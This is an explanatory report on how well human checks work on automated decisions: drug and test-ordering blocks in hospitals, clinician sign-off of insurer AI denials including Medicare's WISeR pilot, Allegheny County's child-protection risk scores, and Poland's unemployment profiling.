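The outcome measure also has problems. It counts a desired response whether the doctor reconsidered or forgot to phone, so the trial probably scored the four delays as successes. But HealthExec reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the block group were for warfarin. Some of those doctors may have stopped the antibiotic, as the pop-up instructed, and then ordered warfarin again, which would make the block look less effective than it was. The ten-minute limit may also understate the control group's results, because the trial didn't count cases where a pharmacist phoned after fifteen minutes and changed the doctor's mind.

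### A warning that only asks for an answer

Phone calls are inconvenient, so a hospital might hope that a required click would be enough. The same group tested this with warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, another pair that can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a custom alert that required a response or the software vendor's ordinary alert, which didn't.

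The custom alert did no better than the ordinary one, with clinicians giving the desired response to 25% of custom alerts and 28% of ordinary ones. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The custom alert may have slightly reduced inappropriate orders or increased them, but a reduction as large as the phone-call block's is very unlikely. The two trials used different drugs and control groups, so they don't isolate the effect of the phone call. Still, one more click is probably too little effort to make a busy doctor reconsider.

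Some hospitals also call this second kind of alert a "hard stop", which makes the research confusing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a pop-up that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to accept it, put it off or give a reason for refusing, but it was a soft block because they could do any of these without involving anyone else. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and one doctor used the reason box to plead, in capitals, for the removal of an alert "that stops me from starting a visit".

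Doctors overrode 60% of these alerts and put off another 15%. Yet 49.9% of patients in the alert group got treatment in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% in the control group, and blood pressure fell more in the alert group. Doctors often dismissed the pop-up and then placed a similar order elsewhere in the system. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove a warning is useless. The pop-up also led to mistakes. Four patients had to point out a drug on their list that their doctor had apparently ordered by accident.

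### Two blocks on tests

Hard blocks on laboratory tests have a better record. One applies to tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. Up to 15% of healthy adults carry it without being ill, and the most sensitive test can't distinguish a carrier from a sick patient. If a carrier has diarrhoea because of a laxative, a positive test can lead to treatment for an infection the patient doesn't have.

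*Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) describes software at five Michigan hospitals that blocked some orders for *C. difficile* tests. From the fourth day of a patient's stay, it blocked the test if the patient had taken a laxative in the past 48 hours, was under a year old or had recently had the same test. The doctor could stop the laxative and wait two days, or ask the medical director of infection prevention or a deputy to review the case and lift the block.

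Test orders fell by 28% and recorded infections by 58%. There were no reports of harm from delayed testing, and no patient came back to hospital with an infection that a delayed test had missed. ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) reports that testing also fell at 15 other US hospitals that introduced hard or soft blocks.

The fall in infections is less impressive than it looks. The official measure counts positive tests, whatever caused the diarrhoea, so a hospital that tests fewer carriers will report fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill. The measure also affects how much the hospital is paid. The researchers also compared 2018 and 2019 with a period that began in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed much else in hospitals.

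The director or a deputy lifted the block 289 times, and the laboratory ran 248 of those tests. Twenty-six were positive, and the hospitals treated all 26 patients. So about nine in ten tests were negative, even though a doctor had thought each case worth arguing for. But if nobody had been able to lift the block, those 26 patients might have waited longer for treatment. Nobody knows how many orders the block stopped in total, or how many infections went undetected in patients whose doctors didn't ask for it to be lifted.

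The other block is on duplicate tests at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group in Ohio. The clinic first tried a pop-up that doctors could dismiss, but they ignored it, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*. In 2011 it switched to a hard block on 12 tests that the whole medical staff had vetted. The College of American Pathologists reports in *Test utilization improvements drive change for better patient care* that the list now has more than 1,200 tests, none of which any patient needs twice in 24 hours. The block shows the earlier result, and a doctor who still wants the test has to phone the laboratory.

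Procop, Yerian and colleagues (2014), in *Duplicate laboratory test reduction using a clinical decision support tool*, report that the tool stopped 11,790 duplicate test orders in two years and saved $183,586. They looked for harm to patients and found none. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, report that doctors phoned to override only 3% of the blocks.

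The block saves about $16 a test. If the 3% who phoned were the only ones who needed the test, the block saves money overall as long as each wrongly stopped test costs less than about $500. A few minutes of a doctor's time on the phone costs far less than that, but one serious delay would cancel the savings from hundreds of blocked tests.

Gary Procop, the pathologist who led the project, thinks the phone call is essential. He told Physician's Weekly that doctors often don't read the alert, even though it tells them to call, and that many more would bypass the block if they could do so on the screen. Forms that demand an explanation can also be easy to bypass. A Yale team's review of hard blocks, described by HealthITAnalytics, found that many users of one system took the fastest way through it even when this put false information in the patient's record.

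Soft blocks on duplicate tests have had mixed results. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* reports that clinicians at an Iowa hospital overrode more than 95% of the warnings, and that the hospital replaced the warnings with automatic cancellation. But in a randomised trial by Bates and colleagues, summarised in *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals*, doctors cancelled 69% of the orders that set off a reminder, which showed the earlier result if there was one.

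An emergency department in Boston reduced unintentional duplicate laboratory orders without interrupting doctors. If someone had already ordered a test during the visit, the software outlined its checkbox in red before the doctor chose it. Horng and colleagues found that unintentional duplicates fell by 49%. Doctors had no reason to resist, because nobody wants to order the same blood test twice by accident. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes warfarin with an antibiotic may well know about the interaction and have decided to go ahead anyway.

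### Why the drug block did more damage

| | Warfarin and antibiotic | *C. difficile* test | Same-day duplicate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the blocked order was right | Unknown; clinicians reordered after 43% of alerts | 26 of 248 tests run after an override were positive | Doctors insisted on about 3% |
| If the order was right and nobody lifted the block | The patient went without a drug | The diagnosis came later | The doctor still had the earlier result |
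| Who could lift it | A pharmacist, by phone | The infection-prevention director or a deputy | The laboratory, by phone |

The third row doesn't explain much. All three blocks relied on the doctor contacting a colleague, and none of the studies reports how long that took. In Philadelphia, the trouble seems to have come from doctors not making the call. If held orders had gone straight to a pharmacist, with a time limit for an answer, the process would not have depended on doctors remembering to call.

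The blocks on tests were safer mainly because forgetting to call mattered less. Missing a duplicate test usually changes nothing, because that morning's result is still on the screen. The blocked test orders were also more often wrong, at least for duplicates, because the clinic chose only tests that nobody should need twice in a day. Differences in how closely people looked for harm may matter too, since the Philadelphia team checked every month for delayed treatment, whereas the Michigan hospitals relied largely on reported problems and readmissions.

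Strom would reserve hard blocks for cases where there is no alternative, such as an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Such an order is almost never right, and treatment for acne can be delayed.

### Fewer warnings, better aimed

The 2025 review by Bell and colleagues is more favourable to alerts in general. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies it covers. Results were weaker in the more careful designs, with alerts helping in 8 of the 13 randomised trials compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which did not allow for seasonal changes. Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. The review includes the Philadelphia trial among the studies where alerts improved prescribing, so the number of such studies is a poor guide to whether a block is worth having.

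The type of alert also matters. In studies where the reviewers could separate the types, alerts about doses outside the normal range improved prescribing in six of seven, but alerts about drug interactions did so in only five of ten. One of those five, a large Dutch trial published in 2024, tested interaction alerts tailored to intensive care. The alerts reduced dangerous drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

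Alerts need good data to flag the right orders. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial in 2022 and 2023 of alerts for errors with two newer blood thinners. Of 243 alerts, 16 (6.6%) were false because records were incomplete. That rate is low for this field, although it leaves out alerts that were accurate but of no use to the doctor.

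Removing some warnings may not be enough to restore doctors' attention to the rest. In one study, after researchers switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity, clinicians accepted the advice on 7.4% of the orders that triggered alerts, an increase of only about two percentage points.

Machine learning could make the selection more precise. Another group trained a model to predict whether a doctor would accept a given warning about a duplicate test, so that the software could hide warnings the doctor would dismiss. The researchers tested this only in a simulation, where it reduced the number of warnings with little effect on duplicate tests. The approach is riskier for drug orders, because doctors sometimes ignore useful warnings, and a model trained on their decisions would learn to hide those too. In the study of 340,000 alerts, most of the kidney warnings that doctors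 overrode deserved attention.

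## Insurance denials that a clinician must sign

A health insurer can also stop a doctor-ordered treatment by refusing to pay for it. Many insurers now use software to sort coverage requests, and some lawmakers and regulators have responded by allowing the software to approve a request on its own but requiring that a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse one.

The rule requires a clinician to sign denials in order to catch the software's wrongful refusals, which may leave sick people without care. It treats wrongful approvals as less harmful because they cost the insurer money and only sometimes lead to procedures that patients didn't need.

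### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large insurer, was meeting that requirement. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and set aside the mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

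Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for certain routine procedures, not AI, and that it ran after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a patient can still receive the bill. The doctor's signature adds something only if a mismatch of codes doesn't settle the matter, and in that case the doctor needed to read the file.

The other case concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar place after leaving hospital. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off care, that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% appealed. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to decide coverage.

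In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A US Senate subcommittee had reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* goes further, stating as fact that insurers' algorithms substantially raised refusal rates and often ran without human oversight.

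### What the new laws ask of the signature

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health plan's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. Any AI tool the plan uses must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Regulators may inspect the tool.

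A doctor who signs fifty refusals with one click could claim to satisfy the first part of that law, but hardly the second. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, more directly requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making a refusal, even in part.

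Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws of this kind, and a 2024 federal rule against using AI as the sole basis for a denial. European law also requires human review of some automated decisions. State insurance laws leave a large gap because they generally can't regulate coverage decisions in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The patients in the nH Predict case had Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers.

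### One request under WISeR

In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed advance permission to treat a patient. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has changed that for about a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services describes the process in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) and *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

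1. A doctor who plans one of these treatments may send a request, with the patient's records, to the company or to Medicare's regional claims processor, which passes it on.
2. The company's software compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It may approve without a clinician, and the approval lasts 120 days. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible.
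3. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must first review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules.
4. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail.
5. The doctor may resubmit the request as often as they like, and may ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition.
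6. The doctor may also treat the patient despite the refusal and send in a claim. Medicare will deny the claim, and the doctor or patient can then appeal.

A patient can appeal only after a claim is denied. A patient who gives up on a treatment after step 4 has no claim, so cannot appeal.

Doctors don't have to ask for approval in advance. If they don't ask, the claims processor suspends payment after the treatment and the company requests the records. A clinician reviews every such claim, but Medicare denies the claim if the records don't arrive within 45 days.

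The claim fails if the doctor doesn't answer. If the company misses the three-day deadline, the request stays pending rather than being approved automatically.

The clinician's review also doesn't cover every refusal. The company may dismiss a request that lacks, for example, a valid patient number, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. Dismissal is reasonable for a form sent to the wrong state, but the patient still has to wait while somebody corrects it.

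### What the company earns by refusing

CMS pays these companies a share of what Medicare saves when a refusal stands, and nothing for an approval. The regional processors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of doing so, according to Hanson's (2026) Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the parts of the calculation. For a refusal before treatment, they amount to

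payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *r* × *q*.

*B* is the average amount Medicare has recently paid when patients in that state had the treatment. The discount *d* is the fraction of claims that the regional processors already refused. It keeps CMS from paying for savings it would have had anyway. The company's share is *r*, and *q* is a multiplier for quality. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, which reports a lawsuit's allegations, puts the share at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%.

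With a treatment that costs $2,000, a discount of 3%, a share of 20% and no quality penalty, a refusal earns $388.

Several terms are meant to discourage companies from refusing too many requests. CMS pays a company only once for the same patient, treatment and doctor in any 120-day period, however many times the company refuses the request. It pays nothing if a resubmission succeeds within that period, and takes the money back after a successful appeal. The company bears the cost of every repeat review. CMS also audits decisions, and can withhold payment, demand a plan for improvement or expel a company.

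These terms help, but they leave room for a company to profit from doubtful refusals. Suppose a refusal has an 80% chance of being overturned and a clinician's review costs $25 (ten minutes at $150 an hour). The company expects to earn 20% of $388, about $78. It spends $25 on the first review and an average of $20 on a second, leaving a profit of about $33. If each review takes twenty minutes, the company loses about $12 on the same refusal. The figures are invented, but they show that requiring clinicians to spend real time on a refusal would also make weak refusals less profitable.

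The penalty for poor quality looks small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that obtained the programme's records by suing CMS, reports that low scores reduce payments by 5% to 10% (EFF, 2026). Unless CMS takes stronger action, a company that loses 10% of its pay can make it up with 11% more denials that are not overturned. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

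The plan to exempt reliable doctors creates another conflict of interest. A doctor with at least ten requests qualifies if the company approves at least 90% of them. CMS pays the company nothing for refusing an exempt doctor's request, so the company, which decides whether to refuse requests, gains by keeping doctors below 90%. Two refusals are enough to disqualify a doctor with ten requests. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that the exemptions would start in Washington state on 6 July.

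### Sixty-two per cent, then eighty-four

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Private Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90%, though for a different mix of treatments.

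If 84% is the share of all requests that eventually succeeded, then 58% of those that failed at first (22 of every 38) later succeeded. Crowell & Moring describe the 84% as the result of human review of requests that the AI had denied. If 84% of those denied requests succeeded, the share of all requests that succeeded would be about 94%.

When the physician stepped in matters even more. If it was at step 3, before any refusal went out, clinicians were overruling the software more often than not, and the checkpoint was working. If it was after a resubmission, clinicians had already signed refusals that the company then reversed, perhaps because the doctor had sent better records or because the first review was poor. Cohere Health, the Texas company, says that its technology is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which could be true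 in either case.

EFF's records show that two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. These counts don't show how many refusals were wrong.

Use of the targeted treatments has fallen. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the other states, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the first half of 2026 and the other targeted treatments fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services outside the programme didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.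 Neprash said that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Her data also wouldn't distinguish care that was refused from care that was delayed or that doctors never requested.

### Waiting for an answer

The clearest evidence of trouble so far concerns delay. EFF reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days. According to Hanson's account of letters from CMS to four of the six companies, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for as long as 23 days, and the Arizona company had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS also told Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete and that its "denial patterns" raised questions.

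The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals by their trade association, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The association has an interest in the matter, and the results appeared in a report by a Democratic senator who opposes WISeR, but they are consistent with CMS's own letters. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a veteran in the state who couldn't walk because of back pain. Virtix took three weeks to refuse his injection, and getting it approved took another four.

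About a month before the launch, Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This is a kind of safe state, since Medicare pays for some waste but no patient is refused. But default approval doesn't help a patient whose doctor never hears about it, and doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits, in some cases more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes with a decision.

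CMS had tried to limit the harm from delay by excluding emergencies and treatments that can't safely wait. That is sensible, given what happened with the blocked antibiotic orders in Philadelphia. But an internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF released, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A wait of several weeks would be far more dangerous for some patients who need these services.

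### The government's case, and the attempt at repeal

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards unnecessary treatment. CMS cites an official estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Skin substitutes are the most striking example. Their average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, and they made up 83% of spending on the treatments WISeR covers. Unneeded procedures also cause pain, bleeding and infection.

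After an earlier CMS programme required permission for non-emergency ambulance trips, spending fell, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is good evidence that prior permission needn't harm patients. It is weaker evidence about the effects of paying the reviewer a share of the savings, which CMS calls a "novel payment approach".

Critics say that WISeR replaces one bad incentive with another. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) argues that it puts up administrative barriers and delays critical care for those who need it most. TechTarget reports that others doubt the value of the clinician's signature, arguing that busy reviewers will often defer to the AI.

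In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (Congressional Record, 2026). The GAO didn't decide whether the programme was harmful, but its ruling let opponents seek a repeal by a faster route.

The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up the repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. A temporary spending law kept the programme going, and it was still running in early November 2026. That law expires on 11 December, and Democrats, who led the repeal attempt, take control of both chambers on 3 January.

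### Making the signature a decision

A clinician needs time to disagree with the software. At Cigna's average pace, one person could sign 20,000 refusals in under seven hours. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work for seven clinicians. The real workload would be larger because clinicians must also read the requests they approve. Still, a company that earns hundreds of dollars from a refusal can afford careful review. The WISeR guide sets a maximum time for a decision but no minimum time for the review.

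The clinician also needs the patient's full record, and should ideally form a view before seeing the software's. WISeR's wording slightly discourages this, since the clinician's task is to "confirm" that a request fails. People can resist a wrong recommendation, as staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have done, but this is easier when the screen doesn't show the recommendation first. Requiring a reason tied to a specific coverage rule and page of the record would make it harder to sign fifty denials at once.

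A reviewer on a fixed salary may still feel pressure to sign denials if their employer earns money from them. CMS could pay the companies the same fee for every correct decision, whether approval or denial. This would remove their financial reward for denying requests, but also some of their reward for finding waste.

A seeded test could show whether clinician review works. CMS could slip in 100 requests that independent doctors agree Medicare should cover, have the software mark them for refusal, and count how many the clinicians approve. The signature is a real safeguard if they approve 95, but a formality if they approve only 10. CMS's audits are useful for checking final decisions against the coverage rules, but they can't separate the clinician's contribution from the software's. For that, CMS would also need to know how often clinicians overrule the software, and in which cases they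 were right.

### Why winning an appeal doesn't stop the next refusal

An appeal can reverse an automated denial only after the patient has waited, paid for the care or gone without it. Someone also has to know the procedure and have the energy to use it.

An appeal system can correct few wrong refusals even when it nearly always sides with the patient. According to the figures alleged in the nH Predict case, patients appeal 0.2% of refusals and win 90% of those appeals. Out of 10,000 refusals, that is 20 appeals and 18 wins, which leaves 9,982 refusals in place. Those aren't all wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even one in ten of the original refusals was wrong, appeals corrected 18 of 1,000 errors, or less than 2%.

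Taking back the payment after each successful appeal has the same weakness. A company in that position would return the money for 18 refusals and keep it for the rest. Resubmitting a request under WISeR is much easier than appealing and probably corrects far more mistakes, but it also corrects only one patient's case at a time. If the software misapplies a coverage rule, it will repeat the mistake for the next patient, whose doctor may not resubmit.

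To stop the cause of wrong refusals, someone has to look for a pattern in them and have the power to halt the process. Each month, CMS could have independent clinicians re-examine 200 refusals from each company, chosen at random from all its refusals, including those nobody challenged. If 20 of the 200 were wrong, the company's true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 15%. If the rate exceeded an agreed limit, the company would have to approve every request, as Innovaccer offered to do, until it had found the fault and reopened the affected refusals.

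CMS can intervene and has begun to do so. About six months into the pilot, it ordered Virtix to submit an improvement plan, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. CMS acted because Virtix had missed its deadlines, a problem a company can fix by issuing denials faster.

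## Screening calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County

For about 17 months from August 2016, software showed staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania the wrong risk scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Unlike the clinicians who sign insurance denials in batches, they had heard the details of the case and could look up the records themselves.

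### How a call gets a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate every report of child abuse. State law lets the county decide whether to investigate other reports, which are mostly of neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county investigates a little under half of these.

The worker who takes the call asks for details, looks through county records on the people involved, and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool draws on the same records, including earlier child-protection cases and criminal history, and produces a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

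*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version. One model estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave every child a score, and the screen showed only the highest score across all the children and both models. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the worker saw 15.

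If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a notice that the county was required to investigate. Only a supervisor could decline to investigate such a report, and had to document the reasons. The notice applied to more than a quarter of the children in reports where the county could otherwise choose whether to investigate.

An investigator visits the family unless a supervisor objects. Either outcome can cause harm, because an unnecessary investigation can be traumatic and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

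### Wrong scores on real calls

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a fault in the scoring tool to study how staff treat wrong scores. The tool's database queries had sometimes returned zero when the records held other values, so a family with a long child-protection history could look as if it had none. The researchers recalculated each score and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. The fault gave them a rare opportunity, because showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

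The study excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% of calls without a score. The remaining 11,802 calls had 27,575 entries for individual children. The study also covered decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county introduced the tool.

Once they had the tool, staff still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more families with high scores and fewer with low ones. Among families whose correct score called for the notice, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

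Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the highest-risk families as often as when the notice appeared.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with the notice and 57% of those who had it by mistake, so the power to override the tool spared the other 43% of wrongly flagged families an investigation. Below the top scores, staff treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct ones.

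The investigators' findings also support the staff's decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with it, although they could see much of the same family history.

### Did anyone notice the error?

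These results don't show that workers recognised wrong scores, because workers who made up their own minds and barely glanced at the number would produce much the same pattern. The shift in decisions after August 2016 suggests that staff didn't ignore the tool altogether. But the rise from 58% to 71% seems to include families whose displayed scores were low, and the notice can't explain those cases. Perhaps running the tool made staff read the records more carefully.

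The study also counts a score as wrong only if the tool miscalculated it. It doesn't test whether staff can spot a correctly calculated score that is a bad prediction for a particular family.

The fault was also easy to correct because it affected what the tool retrieved but not the county's records. A person can usefully override a machine only if they have some information that the machine's error hasn't affected. If the records themselves had been wrong, the worker and the tool would have started from the same mistake.

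De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience also helped, because these workers had learned to read the records before they had a score. They also note that the screen showed none of the data behind the score. Displaying that data might have exposed the fault, or led staff to trust the summary and stop checking. Staff instead compensated for bad scores one family at a time, and the fault continued.

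### What workers knew about the families

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in July 2021. In one case the workers thought a score was high mainly because the tool had counted the risk from a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low but the caller had described a worrying relative who was staying with the family. The county's records didn't show the visit, so the tool couldn't take it into account.

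Repeated reports raise the score, but workers sometimes concluded from the calls that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. They also discounted old events. One worker told the researchers that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research group GroupLens.

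Supervisors had some time to think about each decision. Kawakami and colleagues watched two of them make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, a little over six minutes each. Cigna's doctors spent far less time on a refusal.

Staff were poorly trained on the tool. Most knew very little about how it worked, partly because the county withheld details so that they couldn't tailor what they entered to get the score they wanted. They taught themselves by betting on what score a case would get, or by running a case with and without one relative and comparing the scores. Four of the nine call workers had never done the job without the tool, so experience of working without it, which may have helped in 2016, was already becoming less common.

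The researchers also describe organisational pressures and incentives that could lead staff to follow the score whether or not they trusted it. Staff still overrode the score in some of the cases the researchers heard about, but override records don't show when a worker disagreed with the score and gave in.

### Racial gaps, with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues first calculated that if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

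The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations with these results:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
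| Tool alone, cutoff at 15 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row isn't quite a fair comparison, because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more families of both races. With the cutoff at 18, there would have been far fewer investigations, covering 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the staff's, so the main finding doesn't depend on the cutoff.

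Since the data were corrected, the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool alone or the staff were more accurate. They counted an investigation as right if the child later went into foster care or somebody reported the child again, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. The tool alone was right for 51.0% of children in the original data and the staff for 46.5%, compared with 48.4% and 50.4% in the corrected data. The researchers also doubt that the measure is fair to the staff, who mostly ask whether a child is safe now, whereas the tool predicts events over the next two years.

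### Fewer than one in a hundred in Poland

Clerks in Polish job centres almost never overrode their software. From 2014, a program sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups, and the group determined what help they could apply for. The program used 24 pieces of information, mostly from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. About two thirds of people went into the second group, which got the most resources. Around 30%, many with serious illnesses, disabilities or addictions, went into the third, for which job centres could do little.

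The clerk could accept or refuse each result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks refused "just under 1 in 100". The article bases this on "some early statistics" and doesn't give the number of cases, so the rate may not hold for all five years. In Allegheny County, the figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply that supervisors turned down about a third of flagged reports. Cheng and colleagues put it at 21% of flagged children, using the data that later needed correcting. The Allegheny rates cover only the highest scores and the Polish rate covers every result, but the contrast is still large.

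Clerks should accept results that are right, so a low rate of overrides doesn't prove failure. But a government evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The Polish rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed, because a clerk who wanted a different result could sometimes choose different answers during the interview. AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to suit the unemployed person.

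The Polish clerks had interviewed the people they were sorting, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. AlgorithmWatch blames a lack of time, and fear of trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says the rules also made it difficult to change a person's group. Overriding the program was a personal risk for clerks, who could blame the computer if they accepted its result.

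In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to approve any override of the tool's score, so the call worker didn't carry the responsibility alone. Call workers also turned down reports routinely, since the county investigated fewer than half of them. Staff had gathered information about the family before they saw the score, so they could compare the two. Poor training probably matters less than time and the personal consequences of disagreeing, since the Allegheny staff also had little training on the tool. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters.

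Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the program could use, and the government planned to abolish it by December 2019.

### When overriding makes things worse

An override replaces the machine's recommendation with human judgement, which may be worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in jailing grew after the ratings were introduced.

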